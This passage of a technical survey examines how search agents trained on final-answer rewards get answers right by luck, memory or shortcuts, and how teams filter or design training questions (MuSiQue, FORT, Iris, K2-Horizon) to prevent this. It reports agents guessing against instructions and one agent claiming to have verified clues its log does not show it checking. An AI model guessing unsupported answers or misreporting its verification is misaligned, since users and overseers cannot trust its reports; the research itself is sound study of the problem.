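The experts found at least one error in 97.3% of the runs that failed and in 36.9% of those that succeeded. The overall error rate was 67.7%, which implies that about 1,370 runs succeeded and roughly 500 of these contained an error. That is the largest such count in these studies, though not all of the errors were in the search. An agent can also misread a condition or miscalculate without affecting the result, or other evidence may settle the answer despite the error. The annotation screen also showed the experts the reference answer, which could have made them more lenient towards successful runs.

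One of the successful runs had to identify an essay on a 19th-century conflict that a history student wrote in 2008. The clues included seven talks the author gave on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent delegated the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri had given the seven talks. The log shows no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report, claimed to have verified the other clues, and gave the correct title, "Heroes, Cowards, & Traitors: The Crimean War & its Challenge to Russian Autocracy". A final-answer reward would give this run full marks. If the log omitted the second agent's searches, the evidence may have been better than it looks.

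Most errors came when the agents chose between candidates or wrote their final answers. Experts marked 60.5% of the spans in which an agent chose between candidates as errors, along with 51.8% of final-answer spans and 2.9% of retrieval spans. Gaps in the evidence were the most common kind of error, but runs containing them failed less often than runs with some rarer kinds of error, such as skipping a check on one of the question's conditions. This could be because agents often guess correctly when their evidence is incomplete.

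Counting such errors automatically is still difficult. When Wang, Feng and colleagues gave language models a trajectory and asked them to find the errors, the best model reached an F1 of 34 out of 100. Their method, DRIFT, lists the agent's claims, checks the support for each and traces which later steps depend on it. It reached an F1 of 48 to 55 but identified the first error in at most 24% of cases. Many of the simpler checkers found nothing wrong with the essay run, perhaps because its answer was correct.

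Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked individual claims made by six research agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Between 10% and 15% of the claims weren't supported by anything the agent had retrieved. A further 7% to 21% cited a document that didn't support them, although another retrieved document did. The search behind these miscited claims may still be sound. Both rates are probably lower in normal use, because Zhan and colleagues chose questions on which other agents had made many such errors and added 25 that have no answer.

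### Right by accident

None of these studies measures exactly how often a correct answer was lucky, because a model's reasons for an answer are hard to see. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial tasks. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, saw a small table of five candidates and had to name the only one that met the stated conditions, or report that the table didn't contain enough information to decide. One value that could change the answer was marked as not supplied, but a single lookup would have revealed it. The instructions forbade guessing.

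In 64 such cases, the model gave 21 answers without the evidence it needed. Ten of them were wrong and 11 were right by accident, which is about one in five of its correct answers. Exact match would score the model at 84% (54 of 64), but only 67% of its answers (43 of 64) had support.

Guesses were right about as often as they were wrong because each table has two possible hidden values, one that makes the unsupported answer right and one that makes it wrong. Far fewer guesses would succeed on an open-ended question. The number of guesses varied widely. In a later experiment, Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 responses, while Google's Gemma 4 looked up the missing value every time.

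Bronder then continued each of the 33 conversations containing an unsupported answer with three different lookup results. The model always withdrew its answer when the lookup contradicted it and always kept it when the lookup supported it. When the lookup returned nothing useful, the model repeated its unsupported answer every time. Similarly, agents in *LiveBrowseComp* sometimes gave a correct answer after searching a library from which the evidence had been removed.

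A final-answer reward would probably discourage guessing in this test, since a lookup always settles the question.

### What the agents could do before training

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested the untrained model's search behaviour, so a fault that remains after training may have been there from the start. They report only accuracy for untrained models. Search-o1, which prompts a model to search without training it, averages 0.206 with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.396 after Search-R1's training. Accuracy nearly doubled, but these figures don't measure whether the searches got better or worse.

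The other studies can't separate the two causes either. Bronder did no training, and the long research runs came from commercial models whose training is largely undisclosed. Bronder's results do show that a model can guess against instructions even when the researcher hasn't trained it to search. Invalid queries are also more likely to be left over from before training than taught by the reward, because they return nothing that could help the agent answer.

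Two comparisons come closer to showing an effect of training. The first is between Search-R1 with and without the format reward. Adding that reward cut information-think on HotpotQA from 0.564 to 0.236, while accuracy stayed the same. Both versions had the final-answer reward, which did not prevent the drop.

The second stage of DeSA provides the only before-and-after measurement of final-answer training in these studies. During this stage, deficient attempts fell from 14.6% to 7.0%, and the retrieved text contained the answer slightly more often. This counts against the idea that final-answer training always makes searching worse. However, the agent had already learned to search in the first stage, and the result covers only visible faults. Zhou and colleagues scored the finished agent, so it isn't clear whether its thin reasoning came from the first stage, the second or the original model.

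The paper on HaPRL, a method that rewards the search as well as the answer, found that agents trained on final answers became more accurate while the quality of their searches fell. The paper on CaRR, another such method, adds case studies of individual attempts.

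## Removing training questions a model can answer without the search

Researchers can change the training questions and leave the final-answer reward as it is. Before training, they run a solver model on every candidate question under some restriction, such as having no search engine, and drop the questions it still answers correctly. The solver may be the model they plan to train or a different one. Several teams that trained search agents in 2025 and 2026 used such filters, which differ mainly in what the solver may use and how many tries it gets.

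### Solvers with no search engine

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained an agent on the live web. They found no open training set made for this purpose, so they reused older question-answering datasets, with multi-hop questions making up three quarters of the mix. A model may already know the answers to such questions. Zheng, Fu and colleagues dropped any question that the model, before training, answered correctly at least once in ten tries, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025).

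Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University generated multi-hop questions from facts on more than two million web pages to train GLM-5, a large language model. In the first of three filtering stages described in *GLM-5* (2026), a reasoning model without tools attempts each question eight times independently, and any question it answers correctly even once is removed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, applies the same rule using the model to be trained, which removed roughly a quarter of the questions. The recipe uses this rule to avoid rewarding the model for skipping its tools on questions it can answer from memory.

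*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a softer rule, used for an agent called SR²AM. A strong language model tried each web question 32 times without tools, and the rule kept the questions that the model answered correctly in less than 30% of its tries.

### What eight tries can catch

Suppose the solver's attempts are independent and each is right with probability p. A question survives a rule of n tries only if every attempt fails:

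$$P(\text{survives}) = (1-p)^n$$

The table gives the chance that each rule keeps a question. The five-try rule comes from *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), whose training data included questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

| Chance that one attempt is right | No success in 5 tries | No success in 8 tries | No success in 10 tries | Under 30% success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (yes/no or either/or) | 3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1% |
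| 25% (one of four options) | 24% | 10% | 6% | 74% |
| 10% | 59% | 43% | 35% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The eight-try rule removes nearly every question that a solver can guess correctly half the time, even if the solver knows nothing about the subject. About half of 2WikiMultihopQA's questions involve a comparison, so the rule could remove close to half of that dataset. Many of these questions, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, need both hops. Removing them would discard useful training questions, though they also reward guessing.

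The rule works much less well on questions that a solver guesses correctly a tenth of the time, and keeps 43% of them. More tries would remove more of these questions, but also more that the solver gets right only by a rare fluke.

The assumption of independent attempts often fails because a model tends to repeat its answers. Suppose a solver without tools answers "no" to every yes/no question. The rule then removes every question whose answer is "no" and keeps every question whose answer is "yes". A dataset that began balanced would reward an agent for always guessing "yes". Researchers can check for this by counting the yes and no answers that remain.

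### Solvers that can search a little

Testing questions on a solver without tools can't detect a shortcut that needs a search. Unless the solver remembers the answer, it fails all eight attempts at the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father and the IFFHS vote, so the question stays in the training set, even though a single query could find the title.

GLM-5's second stage covers this case by removing questions that an early version of the search agent can solve within a few steps, using basic search, browsing and computation. The AI company StepFun used a similar test for its research agent, described in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). It ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in a standard loop that alternates reasoning with tool use, and dropped every question the model solved. QwQ-32B shares its base model and background knowledge with StepFun's agent but lacks extensive training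 as an agent, so StepFun regards any question QwQ-32B solves as too simple to need special training.

These tests catch answers from memory and from shortcuts, but they also remove questions that the solver answered with a short, sound search. For example, an agent needs only two searches to look up Schmeichel's father and then the vote. The tests suit teams that can generate long questions with a program, but they would probably remove most of HotpotQA.

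*MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test. Its program builds questions about images one hop at a time, merging each new hop into the question. After each merge, it enters the whole question into Tavily, a web search service, and discards the question if the search returns the answer. This directly tests whether a single search can find the answer, and it would probably catch the Schmeichel question.

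The program also compares search queries. A weaker model proposes a query for the merged question, and the program measures its overlap with the query that actually found the evidence, calculated as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both queries. The program prefers the candidate hop with the least overlap and rejects the hop if every candidate's overlap exceeds 0.6.

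Some questions with shortcuts seem to get through the filtering anyway. One of Peng and colleagues' published examples shows a Ferrari and asks which city has a monument to the flying ace whose prancing horse emblem the car's brand adopted. The solver is meant to identify the car first, but the prancing horse is enough to identify the pilot, Francesco Baracca, so a solver can reach the answer, Lugo, without looking at the image.

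To catch such cases, a separate check has GPT-5 try to answer each question without the image and rejects the question if the answer stays the same. The researchers labelled samples of 100 questions and found that this check had cut the share that didn't need the image from 14% to 6%. But in a later evaluation of 444 questions, human annotators judged that about 24% didn't need it. The two groups may have applied different standards, but the second figure suggests that a question can be answerable without the image even when one model fails to answer it that way.

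### Solvers with only the starting document

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, used a different restriction to filter questions for a benchmark. Each multiple-choice question starts from one scientific paper, and the solver has to follow citations to one or two others that contain the answer. The researchers gave three language models the starting paper and the four options but not the cited papers. If the models could still find the answer, the citation hops were unnecessary.

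The filter removed 68 of 1,651 questions, or about 4%. Questions that only one of the three models got right stayed in, so removal seems to have required at least two correct answers. Three models guessing at random would meet that condition on about 16% of four-option questions. The actual rate was lower, probably because one of the wrong options came from a model that answered from the starting paper alone, and solvers that had read only that paper would tend to choose it. The 4% is therefore weak evidence of how many questions would have a shortcut without the options.

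### Grading questions by the number of tries

Before training R1-Searcher, Song and colleagues sorted HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions by difficulty, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search engine to answer them. They called a question easy if the model needed fewer than 10 tries to get it right, medium if it needed 10 to 20, and difficult if it needed more than 20. The main training stage used 3,648 medium questions, 4,500 difficult ones and no easy ones.

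A solver that gets a question right half the time has only a 0.2% chance of failing it nine times in a row, which is how a question reaches the medium grade. The grading therefore removes easily guessed questions, much as an eight-try rule does. But the solver was allowed to search, so the grade doesn't show whether it succeeded by a sound search, a shortcut or memory.

Selecting questions this way was also not enough to make a model search. When Song and colleagues skipped the training stage that rewards making a search, their agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B, stopped searching altogether and answered directly.

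They also trained an agent on a version of the data in which medium questions replaced the difficult ones. The table gives the percentage of test questions for which the agent's answer contained the reference answer. Bamboogle is a multi-hop test that the agent did not train on.

| Test | Without difficult questions | With difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 63.6 | 64.2 |
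| Bamboogle | 51.2 | 52.8 |
| Average | 58.8 | 60.8 |

The agent trained with difficult questions also searched more often. But this comparison doesn't show that removing easy questions helps, because neither version contained any. It also doesn't show that the additional searches were sound, because the scores depend only on the answers.

The variety of the questions mattered more than their difficulty. Training on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA together gave an average of 60.6, compared with 54.6 for HotpotQA alone and 43.6 for 2WikiMultihopQA alone. The agent trained only on 2WikiMultihopQA earned the highest rewards in training but the lowest average in testing. Song and colleagues suggest it may have overfit to a less varied dataset. A filter that removes most questions of one kind could cause the same problem.

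### Which removals change what the model learns

Some filters only save computing time. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) removed 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue questions that its model got right in every trial attempt or wrong in every one, then sampled 5,000 of the rest for GRPO training. The removed questions give GRPO no signal, so dropping them doesn't change the direction of training much. A model can learn bad searches from questions on which a shortcut or a guess works some of the time, and this filter keeps those. The rule of dropping a question after one success in eight looks excessive, but it removes many of them.

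The set of questions that give no training signal also changes as the model learns. For this reason, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), which covers software tools in general and not just search engines, concludes that filtering once before training is unreliable. Its method filters during training, temporarily skipping questions that the model has answered correctly in every attempt over several consecutive passes through the data.

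That method saves time but isn't designed to find questions whose answers the model memorises during training. To catch these, researchers would have to repeat the tool-free test as training continues.

### A filter tests one solver

Whether a question can be answered without the search depends on the model. GPT-5, for example, answers far more of HotpotQA closed-book than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so a filter that used Qwen2.5-7B would keep many questions that GPT-5 can answer from memory. It therefore makes sense to run the test on the model that will be trained or, as StepFun did, on a solver with the same background knowledge as the agent. A stronger solver is also reasonable, but it will remove some questions from which the weaker model could have learned to search.

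AgentHop shows how much models can differ on questions that have already passed a filter. On the final benchmark with no documents, DeepSeek-chat, one of the three models in the filter, scored 18.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.3 codex, which was not in the filter, scored 48.6% without taking any of the intended steps. It may have known the papers, or been better at spotting the correct option by its wording.

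*Harnessing Uncertainty* started with data that the DeepResearcher team had already collected and filtered, and filtered it again with a newer model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. The model attempted each question five times without searching, then eight times with a search workflow. The paper removed the questions the model consistently got right, which left 17,000.

### Hard questions and lucky answers

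Filtering out easy questions doesn't improve the searches on those that remain, and a larger share of the right answers to harder questions may be lucky. Suppose an agent guesses right 5% of the time when it fails to complete a sound search. The table compares an easier question, where the agent completes a sound search 64% of the time, with a harder one, where it does so 5% of the time.

| | Easier question | Harder question |
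|---|---|---|
| Right after a sound search | 64% | 5% |
| Right by luck | 1.8% | 4.75% |
| Lucky share of right answers | 3% | 49% |

The second pass in *Rufus-Air* gives the model eight attempts at each question, with tools, and keeps the questions it gets right one, two or three times. This left about 2,200 questions. The rule would keep the harder question in the table 56% of the time and the easier one 10% of the time. It is meant to find hard but solvable questions, though one lucky answer is enough to make a question look solvable.

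The recipe also deducts 0.1 from an agent's reward if it runs out of steps without answering. If a wrong answer earns 0, guessing scores higher than not answering, and the filter leaves questions on which a sound search often fails.

### Questions that nobody solves

Every solver may fail a question because its reference answer is wrong. Difficulty filters keep such questions, which increases their share of the dataset. If 5% of the questions have wrong reference answers and a filter keeps only the hardest quarter, those questions can make up 20% of what remains. In training, they mostly waste computing time, but a rare attempt that matches the wrong reference is strongly reinforced.

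Generated questions contain many errors. In MTA-Agent's evaluation, annotators confirmed 89.4% of the answers to individual hops. If errors were independent, 36% of four-hop chains would contain at least one. When Park and colleagues gave their three models all the papers needed to answer, they dropped 434 questions because the models did not agree on the reference answer, more than six times as many as the shortcut test removed.

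In GLM-5's third stage, a verification agent collects the answers that the second-stage agent proposed and checks them and the reference answer against the evidence. It rejects questions with more than one valid answer, inconsistent evidence or a wrong reference answer. This takes more work than counting successes, but it can separate a hard question from a faulty one.

*Neos* (2026), which trains an agent to combine search with reasoning about images, keeps questions that the model answered correctly at most once in three attempts, including those it never got right. This rule produced 1,599 questions, and the researchers' pipeline had already recorded a verified successful attempt for at least the 599 that they generated themselves. Three attempts are too few to measure difficulty well, since a question that the model gets right half the time has a 50% chance of being kept.

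### Losing easy practice

Strict filtering can also remove questions that an agent needs in order to learn. Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of questions and measured its average accuracy on four tests.

| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two existing image-question datasets | 45.23% |
| The same, plus generated four-hop questions | 45.35% |
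| The same, plus generated two-, three- and four-hop questions | 46.24% |
| All of these, plus questions from three more datasets | 49.52% |

They conclude that the four-hop questions were too hard to help much on their own and that the shorter ones helped the model progress. The second and third rows differ by less than a point, so this is weak evidence. As in R1-Searcher's training, a wider range of source questions brought a larger gain, 3.3 points.

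Their explanation is still plausible, because an agent that always fails at long questions may first need shorter ones that it can sometimes answer by a sound search. A filter that removes every question a basic agent can solve in a few steps would remove many of these shorter questions.

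## Writing questions that leave no shorter route

A filter discards only the questions that its solver happens to answer, so it keeps any question whose shortcut the solver missed. Some researchers instead write the questions so that a solver that skips a hop cannot reach the answer.

### Joining single facts into a chain

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, who had also devised the test for disconnected reasoning, built *MuSiQue* (2021) to make a dataset in which each step of a multi-hop question needs the answer to the step before it. They took single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia and joined two of them when the answer to one was a named entity that the other mentioned. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

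A model can get a higher expected reward by skipping to the last hop than by working through the whole chain, because the chance of getting every hop right falls with each added hop. Suppose a model answers any one hop correctly with probability p, and can answer the last hop without the earlier answers with probability r. Training on a k-hop question favors working through every hop only if r is below pᵏ.

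To find pairs with a low r, the researchers trained question-answering models and applied two tests:

1. The models answer the first question with no text. If they do well, the researchers drop the pair, because memory could replace the hop. This test kept 74.5% of the first questions.
2. The models answer the second question with the linking name blanked out, as in "Who succeeded ___?", given its gold paragraph and nine distractors. If they still find the answer, the researchers drop the pair. This test kept only 26.5% of the second questions.

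They then chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops and supplied 20 paragraphs with each. To find distractors, they searched with the single-hop questions after deleting the intermediate answers, so a question about Nujoma's successor would retrieve paragraphs about other successions. They drew the distractors from paragraphs that are gold for other questions, which makes the distractors harder to spot. They also split the data so that no single-hop question, answer or gold paragraph in the training set reappears in the test set. Crowd workers turned each chain into a natural question, producing 24,814 questions.

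A model that reads only one paragraph scored 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. The best model that reads all the paragraphs scored 49.8 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 78.0 for people. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the best model scored 79.8 and people scored 83.2. Trivedi and colleagues trained the models on about 20,000 questions from each dataset, so the larger gap between models and people on MuSiQue doesn't come from a smaller training set.

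The finished dataset still contained some shortcuts. When the researchers repeated the blanked-name test on its validation questions, using models trained on the dataset, 79.0% of the second questions passed. On the other 21%, the models could still do well without the linking name.

MuSiQue's distractors also block shortcuts only when the solver is limited to the supplied paragraphs, and a search agent can look beyond them. The blanked-name test should work better for search agents, because "Who succeeded ___?" is a useless query. But the agent sees the whole question, and a page listing Namibia's presidents could answer both hops at once. Relying on that page would be sound, but it would give the agent no practice in searching twice. Neither test checks for such a page.

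### The cheapest route to an answer

In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this gap between the route a writer intends and the easiest one available. They developed FORT, a method for writing training questions, and used it to train an agent also called FORT-Searcher.

A multi-hop question can be treated as a list of clues. A set of clues is identifying if only one candidate satisfies all of them. The full list has to be identifying, but a smaller set often is too. In the HotpotQA question about the shipbuilding industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures, the last clue is enough to identify him, so an agent that verifies it can ignore the others.

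To define the cost of a search, they imagine an ideal solver that follows three rules. It can write queries using only names and values from the question or from earlier results. It answers only when its results verify an identifying set of clues. And it knows nothing about the subject beforehand. All of its successful searches are therefore sound. If D is the average number of searches it makes when it succeeds, then

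$$D \;\ge\; Q^\star \;\ge\; \min_{P}\,\max\{M(P),\ \text{dep}(P)\}$$

Q* is the length of the shortest valid route, and the minimum is taken over every identifying set of clues P. M(P) is the number of searches needed to collect evidence for P if the solver could write any query from the start. The term dep(P) is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each query needs a name or value found by the previous search.

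The bound holds because any successful search has verified some identifying set, so it can't be shorter than the shortest route for that set. That route must collect all the evidence and contain its longest chain, so it is at least as long as whichever of these requires the longer route.

For the Lomako question, suppose the page on the reserve mentions only the bonobo's current name. The solver must read that page before it can search for the bonobo, so it needs two searches. But if its first query can find any page saying that the reserve protects the bonobo, formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee, the shortest route is one search, however many hops the writer intended.

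The bound is better for explaining shortcuts than for measuring them. A low value means that a short route exists, but an agent may not find it. On the open web, nobody can list every candidate that fits a set of clues or every page that verifies them, so Deng and colleagues don't calculate the bound for real questions. A real agent can also be faster than the ideal solver by using its memory.

### Four ways a long question becomes a short one

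From this analysis, they derive four risks. Each example below comes from a recorded search.

| Risk | Question | What the agent did | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page covers several clues | Which holding company grew out of ventures in Apia, Samoa, that a man from the hospitality trade started in the early 1900s? | Its first search returned a snippet that named Grey Investment Group and matched several of the clues | Take facts from different kinds of source and create facts that no single page states |
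| One clue gives the answer away | In which year did four events happen, including the first regular colour programme on a US television network? | It searched for the broadcast alone and settled on 1951 as the main candidate | Choose facts that are true of many things |
| Searchable names or numbers | Which union leader said in the 1980s that people in his province want to work, not protest? | It copied the phrase into a query and found Jack Munro | Leave out names and blur exact values |
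| Prior knowledge | Which legendary queen died after a naval battle in the conflicts that a Roman conqueror set off by crossing a river? | It named Cleopatra before searching | Start from obscure subjects and revise questions that an agent solves too easily |

The risks overlap. The union leader's words are easy to search for, and they also single him out.

FORT starts from an obscure Wikidata entity, preferably one with no English Wikipedia page. Where possible, it begins with a closed loop of related entities, so that the question can describe each one by its relation to the others without naming it. It then gathers facts from Wikidata, web pages, databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps. It also derives new facts by combining sources. For example, if separate records show that two singers performed at the same venue, the question can say that they performed at the same place. A language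 model gives priority to facts that do little to identify an entity by themselves. For Marie Curie, it would choose her work at a university in France over her Nobel Prizes in two sciences.

FORT then blurs the remaining details, for example by changing "1863" to "the second half of the nineteenth century". Finally, a strong search agent tries to answer the draft question. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 searches, FORT revises the question once. One draft asked for the director of a film released in the year of an aviation incident in which the Soviet Union shot something down. The incident began at a place with four runways, and the digits of the film's running time summed to 10. The revision replaces the Soviet Union with "a certain country during the Cold War" and the place with four runways with an international airport, and the digits now sum to a multiple of five.

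The revision fixed 70% of the drafts that the agent had solved too quickly. Among the fixed drafts, the average number of searches rose from 28.7 to 55.6. The share of runs in which the agent named the answer before finding it fell only from 15.7% to 12.4%, so revision does more to lengthen searches than to stop agents from answering from memory.

### Measuring when the answer appears

Deng and colleagues use three measures, all calculated only on runs that ended with the right answer:

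- **Retrieval calls:** the number of searches and page requests in the run.
- **First appearance:** the first round in which the right answer appears in a search result or in the agent's own text. One round can contain several calls.
- **Answer before evidence:** the share of runs in which the agent wrote the right answer before any result contained it.

Call counts alone can be misleading. On OpenSeeker, an open dataset for training search agents, a strong model averaged 50.2 calls per successful run, but the right answer had already appeared by round 2.5 on average. In 20.0% of the runs, the model named the answer before finding it. Whether the later calls were careful checking or wasted detours, the agent had less searching to do than 50 calls suggest.

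The first appearance of an answer doesn't prove there was a shortcut, because the right name may be in a list that the agent has no reason to notice. In the runs examined, answers tended to appear later when the chain of dependent searches was longer, but the correlation was modest, at 0.31 for the open datasets and 0.36 for FORT.

Human checks largely supported the answer-before-evidence measure. Three annotators read 200 runs without knowing how the program had classified them. They found early answers in 89% of the runs it had flagged and in 3% of the others. As with the models in *LiveBrowseComp*, though, an agent that names its answer early may later find good evidence for it.

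To test whether the results depended on the strong model, the researchers repeated the comparison with a weaker one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 200 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | First appearance (round) | Answer before evidence | Retrieval calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 27.3% | 47.8 | 49.5% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 2.1% | 20.6 | 97.5% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 5.6% | 30.6 | 99.0% |
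| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 31.9% | 84.7 | 67.5% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 7.4% | 47.7 | 94.0% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 11.8% | 92.1 | 59.5% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 10.7% | 141.0 | 60.5% |

FORT's questions kept the answer hidden longest. The model answered about as many of them correctly as it did REDSearcher's, so they weren't just harder. But three datasets with much easier questions had lower rates of answers appearing before evidence. This may be because an easy question gives the agent little time to think of an answer before a search finds it. If so, the rate is a poor measure of how well a dataset resists answers from memory unless the questions being compared are equally hard.

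### What the controls change

Deng and colleagues then removed six of the controls one after another, testing each version on 3,000 questions. They also tested three of the controls separately. The table shows both sets of results, again with the strong model.

| Version | Accuracy | Retrieval calls | First appearance (round) | Answer before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7% |
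| Without obscure subjects | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3% |
| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 78.6 | 14.2 | 13.7% |
| Without blurred values | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8% |
| Without all six controls | 92.0% | 30.7 | 4.5 | 26.1% |

Blurring had the largest effect on accuracy and on when the answer appeared. Obscure subjects did the most to prevent early answers, although removing them raised the rate of such answers by only 2.6 points.

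Shortcuts through memory became more common without the controls. The agent named the right answer before it had any evidence on about 8% of all questions with the controls (12.7% of the 64.2% it answered correctly) and on 24% without them (26.1% of 92.0%). These are shares of all questions because the rate of early answers covers only successful runs, and the easier version has more of those. The rise in accuracy doesn't show that shortcuts returned, because blurring makes a sound search harder too.

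To test whether the controls also produce better training data, the researchers trained the same starting model on four sets of 3,000 runs, three from the open datasets and one from FORT.

| Training runs | Retrieval calls | First appearance (round) | Answer before evidence | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open datasets, short runs | 30.0 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7 |
| Open datasets, medium runs | 65.0 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7 |
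| Open datasets, long runs | 100.0 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7 |
| FORT | 100.0 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9 |

At the same number of calls, FORT's runs gave a score 3.2 points higher. Longer runs from the open datasets had already raised the score by 5.0 points, so search length mattered too. If each score comes from one pass through BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the standard error of the 3.2-point difference is about 1.9 points, so some of the gap may be due to chance. FORT also differs from the open datasets in its subjects, sources and wording, any of which could have helped.

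The comparison within FORT is cleaner. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on runs from the full method scored 61.9 on BrowseComp. The score fell to 58.1 without the loops, the obscure subjects and the derived facts, and to 54.9 without any of the six controls.

### Demonstrations instead of rewards

Deng and colleagues trained these agents with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example text, and never with a final-answer reward. The examples for the finished agent were 40,000 successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results show that FORT's questions lead a strong model to produce better examples, but they are only indirect evidence about how reinforcement learning would turn out with the same questions.

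There is reason to expect a benefit, because GRPO strengthens a shortcut that succeeds more often than the intended route, and FORT's controls make shortcuts succeed less often. But an agent in reinforcement learning tries each question many times and learns from whatever works, so it could find a shortcut that the strong model never used. FORT's questions are also hard, so a larger share of the right answers may be lucky.

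Learning from successful runs also shares a weakness with a final-answer reward. The researchers kept runs that reached the right answer, so the training examples could include faulty searches. In the FORT training runs compared above, the model named the answer before finding it 9.2% of the time.

FORT-Searcher still made large accuracy gains. Its 35-billion-parameter version scored 83.3 on BrowseComp, compared with 62.9 for the model it started from. Like FORT's questions, BrowseComp's identify their targets through vague clues, so training on FORT's questions may help especially on that test. The version also gained 4.3 points on xbench-DeepSearch and 11.8 on WideSearch. All three tests score only final answers, so they don't measure whether the searches became sounder.

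### Hiding names and checking links

*Iris* (2026) describes two search agents trained with a final-answer reward. Its pipeline takes a web page and the pages it links to, extracts the entities and relations, and has a language model write a question that uses at least a set number of connected relations. It then replaces the name of every entity except the answer with a description, which must identify the entity uniquely without using its name or any alias.

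The rewriting prevents an agent from copying a name into a query, but a unique description still identifies an entity by itself, and FORT avoids clues that do this. An agent could search for the description of an entity in the middle of the chain and skip the hops before it. On the Lomako question, for example, a description that singles out the bonobo would let an agent answer without finding the reserve.

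The pipeline keeps a question only if a reference model fails it closed-book and solves it when given the extracted facts. The test with the facts can catch a wrong reference answer, but it can't reveal a second valid answer outside those facts. Neither test shows whether a single search would be enough to answer the question.

The developers trained the agents on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, in which a judge model gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, they took the questions that the agent solved in at most half of its attempts and used the shortest successful attempt at each as a new demonstration. To exclude lucky and trivial solutions, they required each of these attempts to have a minimum number of rounds with a tool call. This may not be enough, because OpenSeeker's results show that a run can contain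 many calls after the answer has appeared. Choosing the shortest remaining attempt could even favour a shortcut.

The smaller Iris agent scored 82.2 on BrowseComp, close to FORT-Searcher's 83.3, and the two started from the same model. Their training recipes differ in so many ways that this comparison doesn't show whether the reinforcement learning helped or harmed the searches.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes stricter checks on the facts themselves. Its pipeline builds chains by following links between Wikipedia articles. For every link, it finds the passage that mentions the next entity and extracts a supporting quotation. If any link lacks such a passage, it discards the whole chain. Without this check, a language model might invent a plausible relation, and an agent could then get the reward only by luck or memory.

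The pipeline writes each question from the widely linked end of the chain towards a more obscure answer, which makes a second valid answer more likely. A question about a famous university's graduate, for instance, would fit thousands of people. The pipeline therefore lists the entities that satisfy the last relation and, if there is more than one, adds attributes that are true only of the intended answer in that list. Each attribute has to be general enough to describe many other things, so that it doesn't give the answer away. K2-Horizon and FORT both rely on individually weak clues that together narrow down the answer.

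The pipeline also replaces the names of entities inside the chain with descriptions and rejects any rewrite in which a name survives. It produces questions at five levels of difficulty, from two hops with no hidden names to six hops with four. It then keeps a question only if a strong model fails all eight attempts to answer it from memory and an agent with the search engine succeeds at least once in eight attempts, but not too often in the first four.

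As with the filter in *Rufus-Air*, one lucky answer is enough to make a question look solvable. The supporting quotations are a better safeguard here, because checking the facts against them doesn't depend on whether the agent guessed correctly.

### Questions that don't describe the route

FORT, Iris and K2-Horizon hide the names in a question, but the question still tells the solver which relations to follow. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions that give no such directions. It contrasts three ways of asking for the same person, the Australian footballer and broadcaster Graham Cornes:

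- **The route is in the question.** Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?
- **The question describes the answer.** Which radio presenter at 5AA is a former footballer at least 20 years older than his wife, who was a Labor candidate in 2007?
- **There are no hints.** Who is the father of Kane Cornes?

2WikiMultihopQA contains a milder version of the last type. As *ConRAG* (2026) points out, the dataset's inference questions merge two relations into one, such as "paternal grandfather", so the wording doesn't hint at the bridge.

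On the open web, an agent can answer the question about Kane Cornes's father with one search. WebDetective therefore uses a copy of Wikipedia with the names along a chosen chain masked, so that an agent can discover each name only by visiting the page before it. The agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband Graham.

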